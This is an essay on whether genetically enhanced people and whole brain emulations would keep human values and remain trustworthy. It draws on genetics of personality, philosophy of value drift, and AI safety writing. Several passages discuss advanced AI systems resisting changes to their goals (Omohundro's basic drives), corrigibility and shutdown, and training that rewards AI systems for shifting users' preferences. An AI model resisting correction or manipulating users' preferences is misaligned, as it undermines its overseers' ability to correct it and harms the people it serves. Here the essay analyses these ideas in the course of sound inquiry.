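# Would Enhanced or Emulated Humans Keep Human Values and Stay Trustworthy?

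## Enhanced and emulated people, and what it means to call them aligned

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities above what they would otherwise be. Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would reproduce a particular person's brain in software, closely enough that the software would think and act as that person would. For a long time, people debated both mainly as matters of medicine, fairness or personal identity. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have taken an interest in both because they expect AI systems more capable than any human, doubt that anyone yet knows how to make such systems safe, and would like more capable people to work on the problem first.

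Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways of raising human intelligence, argues for human intelligence amplification (HIA) in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), written under the pen name tsvibt. He argues that few courses of action lead to good outcomes. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. Some problems also allow only one attempt. He thinks building AI more capable than humans is one of them, because he expects a failed first attempt to kill everyone. Somebody must therefore have the right ideas beforehand, and he thinks that nobody has them yet and that greater human intelligence would help people find them. He wants wide access to intelligence amplification, partly so that the moral majority also becomes more capable and can restrain a minority who would misuse their gains.

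In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the same hope "enhanced human labor", meaning work by people whose abilities have grown but whose motivations are still human. He reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, favour a worldwide pause in frontier AI development followed by human enhancement, so that smarter people can work out how to make AI safe. Much of the appeal is the idea that a human brain comes with human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on timing, describes the hope that emulation could "scale trusted human cognition during a critical period". This would help only if the person was trustworthy before being emulated and remained so afterwards.

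### Three cases

Enhanced people and emulations are both *human-derived minds*, meaning that each began as a human person or grew from a human brain design. The behaviour of *trained AI* comes instead from optimisation on data and rewards. Human-derived minds vary widely in how far they depart from an ordinary brain.

*Modest enhancement* is a gain that keeps a person near or just beyond the top of today's human range. Benson-Tilsen has 30 or 50 IQ points in mind. IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A gain of 30 points would therefore take an average person to a level that about one person in 44 reaches today, and a gain of 50 points to a level that fewer than one in 2,000 reach. The same gain would take someone already near the top beyond what the tests can measure.

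Enhancement would change a person's ability to solve problems. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen counts judgement, creativity and empathy as part of that ability, along with mathematics, but not kindness, agreeableness, determination or conscientiousness. He concedes that in practice "intelligence" will mean IQ, because traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase, and that raising only the easily measured traits could distort people somehow. A modestly enhanced woman would otherwise be familiar, with the usual emotions and a human brain running at the usual speed. Her body would age, and the police could arrest her.

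*Radical enhancement* takes a person's abilities far outside the human range, for example by adding brain tissue or machinery, or by rewriting what is already there. The person would keep a name, a continuous life and presumably most of the old memories, but it is harder to say what else would stay the same. Carlsmith doubts that direct brain control of outside devices would help much, since the lack of it is not what limits human thinking now. Larger gains would come from additions that take part in thinking, which includes noticing things, wanting them and judging that they matter. The most useful interventions therefore also have the most potential to change what a person cares about. Carlsmith notes that an intervention becomes much less useful for the purpose if it warps human values too much.

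*Emulation* replaces the brain altogether. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches the original system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

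A faithful emulation would therefore keep the person's memories, habits and attachments, because it would keep the machinery that produces them. It would have no biological body. It could run faster than the ordinary pace of life, and its owners could copy it, so there could be more than one of the same person. Current mapping methods would also destroy the original brain, because they require researchers to fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and image them.

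Zanichelli and colleagues treat how faithful an emulation must be as an open empirical question. Most present models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond and have much to do with mood and motivation. Readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a 2026 essay, debated the question in the comments. One thought that large brains probably tolerate crude copying, much as artificial neural networks keep working after engineers prune them. Another replied that small random errors may cancel out but a missing signalling pathway would not, and pointed out that a minute quantity of LSD changes the behaviour of the entire brain. A third asked whether an imperfect human upload would lose its alignment or its abilities first. Nobody can answer that yet, and it matters because a copy that had lost its abilities would be obvious and harmless, while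 one that had lost only its values might be dangerous and hard to detect. Carlsmith deals with the difficulty by definition. If the copying is too poor to preserve human motivations, he classes the result with AI rather than with enhanced humans.

### How far the technology has come

Benson-Tilsen thinks the most likely method of modest enhancement is reprogenetics, which means choosing or altering the genes of future children. Companies already screen embryos for parents who want to lower their children's risk of disease. Raising IQ by 30 or 50 points is still a proposal, and nobody has carried out a radical enhancement.

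Emulation requires researchers to record what neurons do in a living brain, map how they connect, and run a model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues describe large advances in all three since 2008, but also much work still to do. Complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 in its brain. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. The largest human sample mapped at the same resolution is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording lags behind mapping. No team has yet captured more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the longest recordings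 cover a tiny part of a lifetime.

Schons, one of the report's authors, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a full map of a mouse brain might now take about five years and $100 million. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated up to 17 years and billions of dollars. Schons finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not within a few years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a few decades, but an Allen Institute scientist worked on the same report as Schons, so the two estimates are hardly independent.

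Some recent claims have been much bolder. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* added that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how little of this the brain model did:

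- An event in the virtual world, such as dust on the antennae, switched on certain sensory neurons in the model.
- The model ran for 15 milliseconds.
- Eon's software read the activity of a small, hand-picked set of neurons as commands, such as "turn left" or "groom".
- A separate body model, which already knew how to walk and groom, carried out the command, and the loop began again.

A few lines of rules in place of the brain would have produced much the same video. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers at the University of Washington then took the argument to a deliberately absurd case. They connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the virtual body of a fly, trained the layers in between by trial and reward, and got a fly that walks. One eLife reviewer objected that worm circuits do produce rhythms, so the worm's wiring may have contributed to the walking. The reviewers still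 accepted the main point, that lifelike movement does not show that anyone has reproduced the brain behind it. The male fly map prompted another round of demonstrations, including a fly playing the video game Beat Saber, and Mineault (2026) repeated in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody has uploaded a fly. The game-playing fly had learned a single track and could not play others.

A mistake of this kind would be more serious with a person. Software that talked as a woman once did and professed the same things might be a simulation that had none of her concerns.

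### What "aligned" means for a person

In AI research, an aligned system is roughly one whose motivations fit what people want from it. Applied to a human-derived mind, the word covers two separate questions: whether the person's values survive the change, and whether other people can rely on the person afterwards.

*Values* here are what a person cares about for its own sake and would act to bring about or protect. A father values his daughter's happiness in this sense, but probably not the salary that pays her school fees. In a *continuity test*, we check whether he still cares about the same things after he is enhanced or emulated. He can pass even if some of his values change, since people revise their values for good reasons throughout their lives and an abler person might find more such reasons. He fails if he ends up with values that his earlier self, well informed, would have rejected.

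The test is hard to apply in some of the cases that matter most. A child whose parents chose its genes has no earlier self, so examiners would have to compare the child's values with what people ordinarily grow up to care about. After a destructive brain scan, the earlier self is dead, and examiners would have only records and the testimony of friends. Passing the test also doesn't show that someone is good, since a cruel person who stays cruel would pass.

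A *reliance test* concerns *trustworthiness*, the disposition to keep commitments and respect others' interests even when unobserved and able to gain by doing otherwise. An accountant who has never stolen under annual audit may still fall short of this standard, because fear of being caught may be all that stops them. Carlsmith suspects that something similar is true of humanity at large. He argues that people can live comfortably with one another's motives in large part because civilisation limits what any individual can do, and that the historical record does not show humans routinely turning down takeovers that were open to them and likely to succeed. He would therefore not assume that enhanced people are safe if they gain the options that others fear giving to AI.

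Trustworthiness is also different from obedience. AI researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets others correct it or shut it down, and Carlsmith says that humans may be reasonably nice by default but are not especially corrigible. An enhanced engineer who refused an order could still be trustworthy, but she would not be if she agreed to it and then secretly did something else.

A person can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a doctor cares about the suffering of strangers as much after enhancement as she always did before. She joins a project to design a drug against an epidemic and promises the review board that she will release nothing without its approval. The board is slow, and she calculates, correctly as far as anyone can tell, that thousands of people will die for each week of delay, so she releases the design without approval. She has kept her values, but the board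 can't rely on her. Enhancement may not have caused this. Perhaps she was always willing to break her word for a large enough good but had never been able to bring one about.

Another case is an engineer who used to love his family, worry about his neighbours and give money to an animal shelter. After the change, he cares about number theory and keeping his word, and very little else. He honours every agreement, tells his employers about loopholes he could have used against them, and doesn't interfere in other people's lives. His employers can rely on him, though he is largely no longer the man his wife married. For a task with clear terms, the review board might well prefer him to the doctor. But it would be a mistake to ask him what sort of world everyone else should live in, because none of his promises cover this and he no longer cares how it turns out.

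So the standard a person has to meet depends partly on the job, and there is more evidence about some kinds of people than others. Researchers can study how very intelligent people behave, which gives at least a starting point for judging modest enhancement. No radically enhanced person exists to study, only people whose brains have changed in smaller ways. No one has yet faithfully emulated even a fly. How much trust would a modestly enhanced person, a radically enhanced person and an emulation each deserve, and on what evidence?

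## The argument that a human brain brings human values with it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that modestly enhanced humans "don't pose a major 'human alignment' problem", because they would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. They make this argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe humans as "pre-aligned" in a way that AI systems are not, and add that the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motivations as the rest of us.

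The people they have in mind would be one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They would notice when they were rationalising, and they would stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't. Their task would be to work out how to build a stable superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with the right aims. They would not have to become superintelligent themselves.

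The argument has four steps:

1. Human values come largely from a brain design that people share and from a human upbringing.
2. Modest enhancement leaves both in place.
3. The job asks only for better research. Nobody has to stay intact while turning into something vastly superhuman.
4. The trust that people ordinarily place in one another therefore carries over to modestly enhanced researchers.

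Yudkowsky and Soares spend little time defending the claim about where values come from. Their one footnote is about the contrast with AI and points to an explanation of why AIs trained to sound friendly won't turn out friendly. For the human side, they rely on what readers already know about people. That is a fair place to start, since everyone has a lot of experience with people and some with very clever ones.

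Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there may still be a human alignment problem "in the weak sense". Someone who acts on behalf of others has interests of their own, and this matters much more in a group whose job is to create a superintelligence. They expect the problem to be tractable if the people start out visibly altruistic and charitable, if their intelligence rises only slowly, and if their institution and its incentives are well designed. They think it is entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. The shared brain is therefore mainly a reason to expect that enhanced people would pass a continuity test. Even for Yudkowsky and Soares, whether others could rely on these people depends on their character before enhancement and the institution they worked in.

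### What else comes with a human brain

Psychopathy, a lasting lack of guilt and of concern for others, occurs in people who have the same basic brain design as everyone else and who grew up among other people, so that design allows for a wide range of characters. In their review *Personality Genomics*, Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues (2025) attribute roughly 30–60% of the variation in personality traits to genetic differences. This genetic share comes from thousands of common variants, each with a minuscule effect. A kind person and a harsh one can therefore differ by many small variations in the same design.

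Commenters on *How to Make Superbabies*, a post that sets out a technical plan for heritable editing of the human genome, disagreed about this. One held that new humans, engineered or not, would be born with fear, love, care, empathy and guilt. They would depend on childhood care and their culture, and would be open to working out shared values with other people. This commenter did not claim that any of this guaranteed safety, and wanted a ban on engineering out such universal traits. Another thought that almost every human mind also has sadism and a will to power, and that greater ability would multiply them. On this view, safe enhancement would require an enormous increase in empathy and an even larger cut in sadism, and parents would refuse because they wouldn't want children who made them feel like bad people. A third replied that humans don't seem to become more sadistic as they get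 smarter and have more options.

Both lists of what comes with a human brain are right. The disagreement is about proportions, and about whether raising intelligence would change them. One supporter of enhancement guessed that 99% of people are either good to others or at least harmless, even when they have the choice. Another reader estimated that 97% are not sociopaths, but that only about 60% would avoid teaming up with one. Neither offered data. Even if the 99% figure is right, a randomly chosen team of 20 would have about an 18% chance of including at least one harmful person. With the 97% figure, the chance of including at least one sociopath would be about 46%. Ordinary life can absorb a few such people, but a small team building a superintelligence might not be able to.

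### Genetic side effects of selecting for intelligence

A genetic variant often affects several traits at once, so parents or clinicians who chose variants for intelligence would change other things as well. Researchers measure the overlap with a *genetic correlation*. It runs from −1 to 1 and describes how far the variants that go with more of one trait also go with more, or less, of another. A 2017 study by the COGENT consortium, *GWAS meta-analysis reveals novel loci and genetic correlates for general cognitive function*, included these estimates:

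| Trait or condition | Genetic correlation with cognitive function | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | −0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| ADHD | −0.35 | 0.16 |
| Anxiety | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Autism | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Openness to experience | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Neuroticism | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| Extraversion | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Agreeableness | 1.24 | 1.24 |

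The correlations for bipolar disorder, conscientiousness, neuroticism and extraversion are too close to zero, given their errors, to count as findings. Most of the others are reassuring, since variants that go with higher ability tend to go with less schizophrenia, ADHD and anxiety. Later studies found broadly similar results. *Splitting schizophrenia* reports correlations with IQ of −0.22 for schizophrenia and −0.07 for bipolar disorder. *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* reports a correlation of −0.19 between general cognitive ability and negative feelings, and no clear link with positive ones. Autism is an exception, because variants that go with higher ability tend to go with more of it. *Autism As a Disorder of High Intelligence* reviews four studies with this result, although all four drew on the same collection of about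 5,000 autism cases.

The sign of the correlation with psychiatric disorders can depend on which trait is selected for. *Shared genetic aetiology between cognitive functions and physical and mental health* used data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found that schizophrenia had a correlation of −0.30 with verbal and numerical reasoning but 0.13 with educational attainment. For bipolar disorder the figures were −0.11 and 0.22. *A combined analysis of genetically correlated traits identifies 187 loci* explains the schizophrenia result: variants acting only on intelligence tend to protect against the disorder, while variants acting on both intelligence and education tend to raise the risk. The difference between the traits matters in practice because one startup described in *How to Make Superbabies* could already tell parents how likely each embryo was to drop out of high school.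 The sign can also differ between kinds of intelligence. In *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders*, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder both correlated negatively with fluid ability, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and positively with crystallized ability, which consists of acquired knowledge and skill.

These correlations are small, but a large enhancement would multiply their effect. A gain of 50 IQ points is 3.3 standard deviations, so the expected change in the other trait is 3.3 standard deviations times the genetic correlation. This assumes that the two traits are equally heritable, that clinicians choose variants only for their effect on intelligence, and that the correlation holds across the whole gain. If 1% of people would ordinarily develop schizophrenia, a correlation of −0.22 would reduce that to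 about one person in 900. If 2% would ordinarily be autistic, a correlation of 0.28 would raise that to about one in eight, or to one in 13 with UK Biobank's lower figure of 0.19. Autism is no sign of bad values, but the calculation shows how far selection for one trait could move another that nobody had chosen to change.

Clinicians could avoid much of this by screening for intelligence and autism together, since a correlation of 0.28 leaves many variants that raise intelligence without making autism more likely. But they can only select for or against traits they can predict.

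### Why kindness is hard to select for

Of the five broad personality traits that psychologists use, agreeableness has the most to do with trust, because it includes compassion, respectfulness and trust in others. The COGENT estimate for agreeableness is a correlation of 1.24, which is useless because a correlation cannot exceed 1 and the error is as large as the estimate.

Much larger samples have since made agreeableness easier to study, though common genetic variants still explain less of its variation than they do for the other four traits. In *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025) pooled data on between 611,000 and 1.14 million people for each trait. Common variants explained 4.8% of the variation in agreeableness and 9.3% in extraversion. Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues (2024),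 in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, had also found the lowest figure for agreeableness, 4.2% in a sample of American veterans. The version of the larger study that *Nature* published in September 2026, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), gives the same range across the five traits, 4.8–9.3%.

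The genes linked to agreeableness also vary more from place to place. The average genetic correlation between groups of Western countries was 0.65 for agreeableness and at least 0.86 for each of the other four traits. Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues suggest in their review that this could be because countries differ in what they consider disagreeable. For example, if Americans considered sarcasm disagreeable and the British didn't, genetic variants linked to sarcasm would be linked to lower agreeableness only in the United States. Parents who selected for kindness might therefore be selecting partly for local manners.

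A commenter defending enhancement under *How to Make Superbabies* thought that light selection for prosociality, altruism and wisdom, along with kind treatment in childhood, would be enough for most children. Current predictors could contribute very little to such selection. The one Schwaba and colleagues tested on new samples accounted for about 1% of the differences in agreeableness. Parents who picked the highest-scoring of ten embryos could expect to raise agreeableness by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In *All of GeneSmith's Comments + Replies*, GeneSmith supports editing for intelligence and hopes to predict personality too one day, but concedes that predictors of personality and interpersonal behaviour "aren't yet very good", because the biobanks behind them collect little besides data on disease. Another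 reader of *How to Make Superbabies* said this was starting to sound like AI, with people pushing ahead on capabilities and hoping to look into alignment later.

Some indirect evidence supports selecting for ability. The *Personality Genomics* review also covers externalising behaviour, a pattern of poor self-control that includes rule-breaking. People who inherit more of the genetic variants linked to it are more likely to be arrested, use illegal drugs and be fired, and the same variants are associated with less education. Selecting for education might therefore reduce such behaviour. But it would not screen out a dishonest person with excellent self-control, who is the more worrying candidate for a sensitive project.

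### Growing up enhanced

Unlike an adult who takes an enhancement, a child whose parents chose its genes for intelligence still has to be brought up, and its upbringing might be unusual. The parents might expect great things of the child, other children might resent it, and governments might take an interest in it.

Twin and adoption studies are partly reassuring. Schwaba and colleagues report in a review that growing up in the same household tends not to make people more alike in personality. If ordinary differences between homes matter so little, an ambitious home might not matter much either. However, the homes in these studies were all within the usual range, and the review finds somewhat stronger effects of the shared home on externalising behaviour. Personality is also different from values. Two equally conscientious people can work hard for very different causes, and a child could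 learn from its family that it owes a great deal to ordinary people or that it is better than they are.

People also choose their own surroundings as they grow up. The same review reports that people with a genetic tendency towards openness had more often moved to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by midlife, which might make them more open still. Enhanced children might seek one another out too. A sceptic in the *Superbabies* discussion asked what would happen if a group of them became friends and acted together. Their friendship might be harmless, but they would learn what is normal partly from one another. There is no direct evidence on any of this, since no enhanced children exist yet.

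This also makes it hard to meet the conditions Yudkowsky and Soares set. They want people who start out visibly altruistic, but the method Benson-Tilsen considers most likely is changing the genes of embryos, and nobody can observe altruism in an embryo. A project could wait until the children were adults and then invite the ones who had turned out well, but that would take about 20 years, and their characters would have formed with the enhancement already in place.

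### How far up the scale the argument reaches

Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem, even after a halt to frontier AI development. They don't expect such people to win a race to build a safe superintelligence within six years. The condition that enhancement should be slow therefore depends on the halt lasting. If the halt began to fail, the project would be under pressure to raise people's intelligence faster and further.

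It might come under the same pressure even without a race. Nobody knows whether minds one or two steps beyond Einstein's would be good enough to solve the problem. If the first group worked for 15 years and got stuck, its sponsors would probably ask for a cleverer second group, and they could describe each increase as modest compared with the one before. The claim that researchers need not become vastly superhuman is a prediction about how hard the problem is, and it could be wrong.

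The argument is strongest for an adult of known good character who gains 30 points and keeps the same brain, friends and memories. Her colleagues would have good reason to expect her to keep caring about the same things, and about as much reason to trust her as before, at least until she had options that nobody had seen her handle. The argument is weaker for a child whose parents selected its genes, because the child's character would still be unknown and selection might have shifted traits that nobody can yet predict. It weakens further as gains approach the edge of the human range, because researchers estimated the genetic correlations from people who already exist. Variants that help in ordinary numbers might have different effects in a child who has far more of them than anyone ever had.

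The premise that the brain design stays in place is false for radical enhancement, which aims to change that design. Yudkowsky and Soares limit themselves to "modestly smarter" humans, and they count it as an advantage of their plan that nobody has to stay sane while becoming millions of times larger. The argument applies better to a faithful emulation, at least at the start, because it would copy both the brain design and the effects of the person's upbringing. But the emulation might then live very differently from any human.

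If an enhancement leaves nearly all of the brain as it was, the argument does not depend on knowing which parts of the brain make people care about one another. An engineer who adds tissue or rewires circuits needs to know which parts these are, and the fact that all humans share them won't help her find them.

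## Telling value drift from moral growth

An engineer who rewires a brain will change the person somehow, so she needs a way to tell whether a change in values is damage. *Value drift* is a change in values that the person, if well informed, would not have endorsed beforehand. *Moral growth* is a change that the person would have endorsed beforehand on seeing the reasons for it. Both definitions rely on the earlier person's judgment. The later person's approval can't show whether the change was drift or growth, because a change that replaces someone's values also replaces the standard they would use to judge the new ones.

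"Well informed" needs limits. If the earlier person hears only a one-line summary of her later opinions, she will reject many changes she would have accepted with an explanation. If she has to live through all her later self's experiences, she becomes her later self and will approve of whatever changes those experiences caused. On a workable reading between these extremes, she learns the facts and the arguments, sees how her later self would treat the people she cares about, and has time to think, but nobody alters her brain or wears her down.

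Drift isn't always bad. A cruel man who becomes kind after a head injury has drifted if, beforehand, he would have despised that kindness however much he knew. Some changes are neither drift nor growth. If a man accepts a million dollars to care less about animals, he hasn't drifted, because he agreed to the change, but he hasn't grown either, because he has seen no reason to care less about them.

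### Three hard cases

A woman with no religion spends two years reading and arguing, concludes that she was wrong about violence, and becomes a Quaker. Her earlier self could follow the same arguments and might well agree, so this looks like growth. Another woman joins a sect that keeps her short of sleep and away from her friends. She is just as sincere and glad, but nothing she heard there would have persuaded her when she was rested, so this is drift. Many real conversions are harder to classify because they depend on an experience, such as a sense of presence during worship, that the earlier person can hear about but can't easily evaluate. Under the definitions, these tend to count as drift, which is a weakness because some experiences teach people things that a description doesn't.

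A heroin user who hates his craving and seeks treatment is an easy case, because he endorses the change in advance. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such a man an unwilling addict and contrasted him with a willing addict, who is content to crave the drug. Suppose a court orders treatment for a willing addict, who later thanks the judge. He would have refused treatment the day before it began, but before his first dose he would have wanted it if he ever became addicted. Whether his earlier self would approve of the change therefore depends on which earlier self we ask. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) raises the same problem for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change, and compares eight possible answers. An enhancement project could choose a date in advance and record each person's considered views before the first intervention, but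 this would not help someone whose values were already damaged by then.

Suppose a father has an upgrade and within a month finds his daughters tedious. He pays their school fees, sees them at Christmas, spends his days on topology and says he has never been happier. He could tell his earlier self that topology is more interesting than children, but this only describes his new preference and gives no reason for it. His earlier self would have refused the upgrade if he had foreseen this, so the father has drifted. A different father might realise after an upgrade that he had been pushing his daughters towards careers that flattered him, and step back for their sake. His earlier self might be ashamed to hear this and agree. Both men now phone home less often, so an examiner could not distinguish drift from growth by counting their calls.

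Happiness afterwards is also weak evidence because other people can manufacture it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* shows that common ways of training AI systems, including those that recommend content, can reward a system for changing what its users want. A clinic that judged its upgrades by clients' satisfaction a year later would have a similar incentive.

### Why a person has reason to refuse

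Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system will protect its goals from modification. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on his website, gives the example of a chess-playing robot that would resist being changed to play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Olle Häggström spells out the reasoning in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). A machine built to make paperclips might consider switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. But it would judge the switch by its current goal, and because switching would lead to fewer paperclips, it would keep the goal it has.

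In one thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee that they would if he took it. Caring about the people his later self would kill is enough reason to refuse, even if he doesn't believe that his values are sacred or that change is bad.

A system that normally protects its goals might still give up part of them to avoid destruction, or for money if it were poor enough. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) adds that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. A person might have the same reason to become more trustworthy, so a blanket refusal to change would rule out some changes that everyone wants. People's values are also less definite than a chess robot's. In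 *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro says that self-improving systems will first want to clarify their goals, for example by deciding how to weigh chess against checkers. A woman who has never had to choose between honesty and her children has likewise not settled how to weigh them, and doing so need not betray anything she valued before.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler question the whole argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second, so she never neglects a goal she has at the time. A critic in an online discussion of the paper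 replied that she goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one.

Another participant in the discussion traced the disagreement to two ways of adding up the future. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, *V*₀ the values someone holds now and *V*ₜ the values they will hold at time *t*. They might try to maximise either of these sums:

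- Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ), which scores every future moment by today's values
- Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), which scores each moment by the values held at that moment

Someone who used the first sum would refuse Gandhi's pill, while someone who used the second would want to acquire values that were very easy to satisfy, such as a love of breathing. Most of what people care about fits the first. A father wants his daughter to be safe in ten years, and it would not comfort him to learn that he will no longer care about her safety by then. So even if Southan and colleagues are right that rationality alone doesn't require anyone to keep their goals, people who love somebody have a reason to keep theirs.

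### How refusal fails by steps

Scott Alexander describes a weakness in this defence in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012). Gandhi refuses the murder pill, but then someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he would still be a pacifist and the money could save lives. He might decide to take five such pills and stop at 95% of his original reluctance. But once he reaches 95%, he minds the sixth pill a little less than he did before. If each version of him is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is killing people.

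For enhancement, suppose that each upgrade keeps 95% of the previous version's values and that only the previous version has to approve it. After *n* upgrades the person has 0.95ⁿ of the original values:

| Upgrades | Share of original values left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 14 | 49% |
| 45 | 10% |

Nobody in the chain approves a loss of more than 5%. To keep 90% of the original values through 14 upgrades, each one would have to preserve about 99.25%. Real values can't be measured in percentages, and the calculation assumes that no later step restores what an earlier one lost, but it shows how much the outcome depends on who approves each version. If the original person had to approve every version and would tolerate a loss of 5% overall, the process would stop after one upgrade.

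The same structure complicates the definition of growth. Fourteen changes might each count as growth to the person just before, and still add up to something the first person would reject. Whether the whole is growth depends on whether someone could explain it to the first person. That would be possible if good reasons led to each change and she could follow them, but if each successive person just minded slightly less, there would be no reasons for her to consider.

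Careful reasoning doesn't remove the problem unless it is perfect. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) start from an earlier proof that the ability to self-modify is safe for a perfectly rational agent that judges the future by its current goals. They then let the agent sometimes choose an option slightly worse than the best one, by at most ε. The agent discounts the future, valuing each step at a fraction γ of the step before. After *t* steps of possible self-modification, its worst-case loss is the smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ), the latter being all the value there is to lose.

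The loss grows because discounting makes distant harm look small. If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the total at stake is 10, so the first error loses at most 0.1% of it, but by step 67 the agent could have lost everything. An agent that always chose perfectly but had slightly mistaken values from the start would lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 2% of the total here, however long it ran. These are worst cases, not predictions for a typical agent, and Tětek and colleagues assume unlimited self-modification and no outside correction. Still, people choose imperfectly and discount the future, so they belong to the group whose worst-case loss grows over time.

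Alexander's remedy is a *Schelling fence*, an arbitrary limit that stands out enough for a person to commit to it in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The friend is the better safeguard because the pills haven't changed the friend's values. Gandhi could also foresee that after five pills he will reason just as he does now, and so he could treat the first pill as a decision about all of them. He would then refuse the first pill unless he trusted the fence.

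### When the change alters the judge

In the cases so far, the earlier person could understand what was on offer. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices this is impossible. Her best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have accepted and say that they love it, but that no human can understand what it is like. You can't know how good that life would be for you without living it. You can't simply trust your friends either, because becoming vampires changed what they care about, and they might be glad whatever it was like. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar. She suggests that if we choose such things rationally at all, we do so because we want to discover who we will become, not because we have compared the two lives.

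Richard Pettigrew replied in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that someone who doesn't know how much she would value an outcome can treat this as one more uncertainty. She considers how good or bad the new life might be for her, gives each possibility a probability based on evidence such as the reports of similar people, and takes the weighted average. This is a good answer for prospective parents, who can ask millions of others, but the first radically enhanced person would have nobody to ask. Averaging also doesn't settle whether she should judge the outcomes by her current values or by the ones she would acquire. Pettigrew addresses that problem in a later book, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values.

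Paul's argument is a weaker objection to a continuity test than to a personal choice about how to live. A mother considering an upgrade may be unable to imagine what it is like to hold a thousand-page proof in mind at once. But she mostly wants to know whether she will still come when her son is ill, and other people can check what she does. The difficulty returns if her reasons for acting become too complicated for her earlier self to follow.

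### Improving a mind without a theory of values

In an old online debate about whether emulation would help with AI safety, one participant argued that engineers can't hold human values constant because nobody has a theory of what those values are. Engineers would therefore have to leave an emulated person almost unimproved or accept that the person's values would drift. The participant thought this drift would accumulate, because a successor with slightly different values would have no reason to restore the old ones. It would stop only when someone became wise enough to keep their own values from changing, and by then those values would no longer be the original ones.

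Opponents in the debate pointed out that human values have changed over centuries without a theory, and that most people don't regard this as a disaster. One also complained that the dilemma doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is. The participant answered that a person's deepest standard may already determine how her everyday likes and opinions should develop, so a change is growth if it follows that standard and drift if it replaces it. The opponent doubted that people have such a standard and thought their values might support one another in loops.

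The dilemma is too strict for modest enhancement within the human range, since people of that ability already exist and have recognisably human values, but it is much stronger for radical enhancement. A single mind rewriting itself would also have to arrange for its own critics, whereas societies change their values in the presence of critics, children and rival societies.

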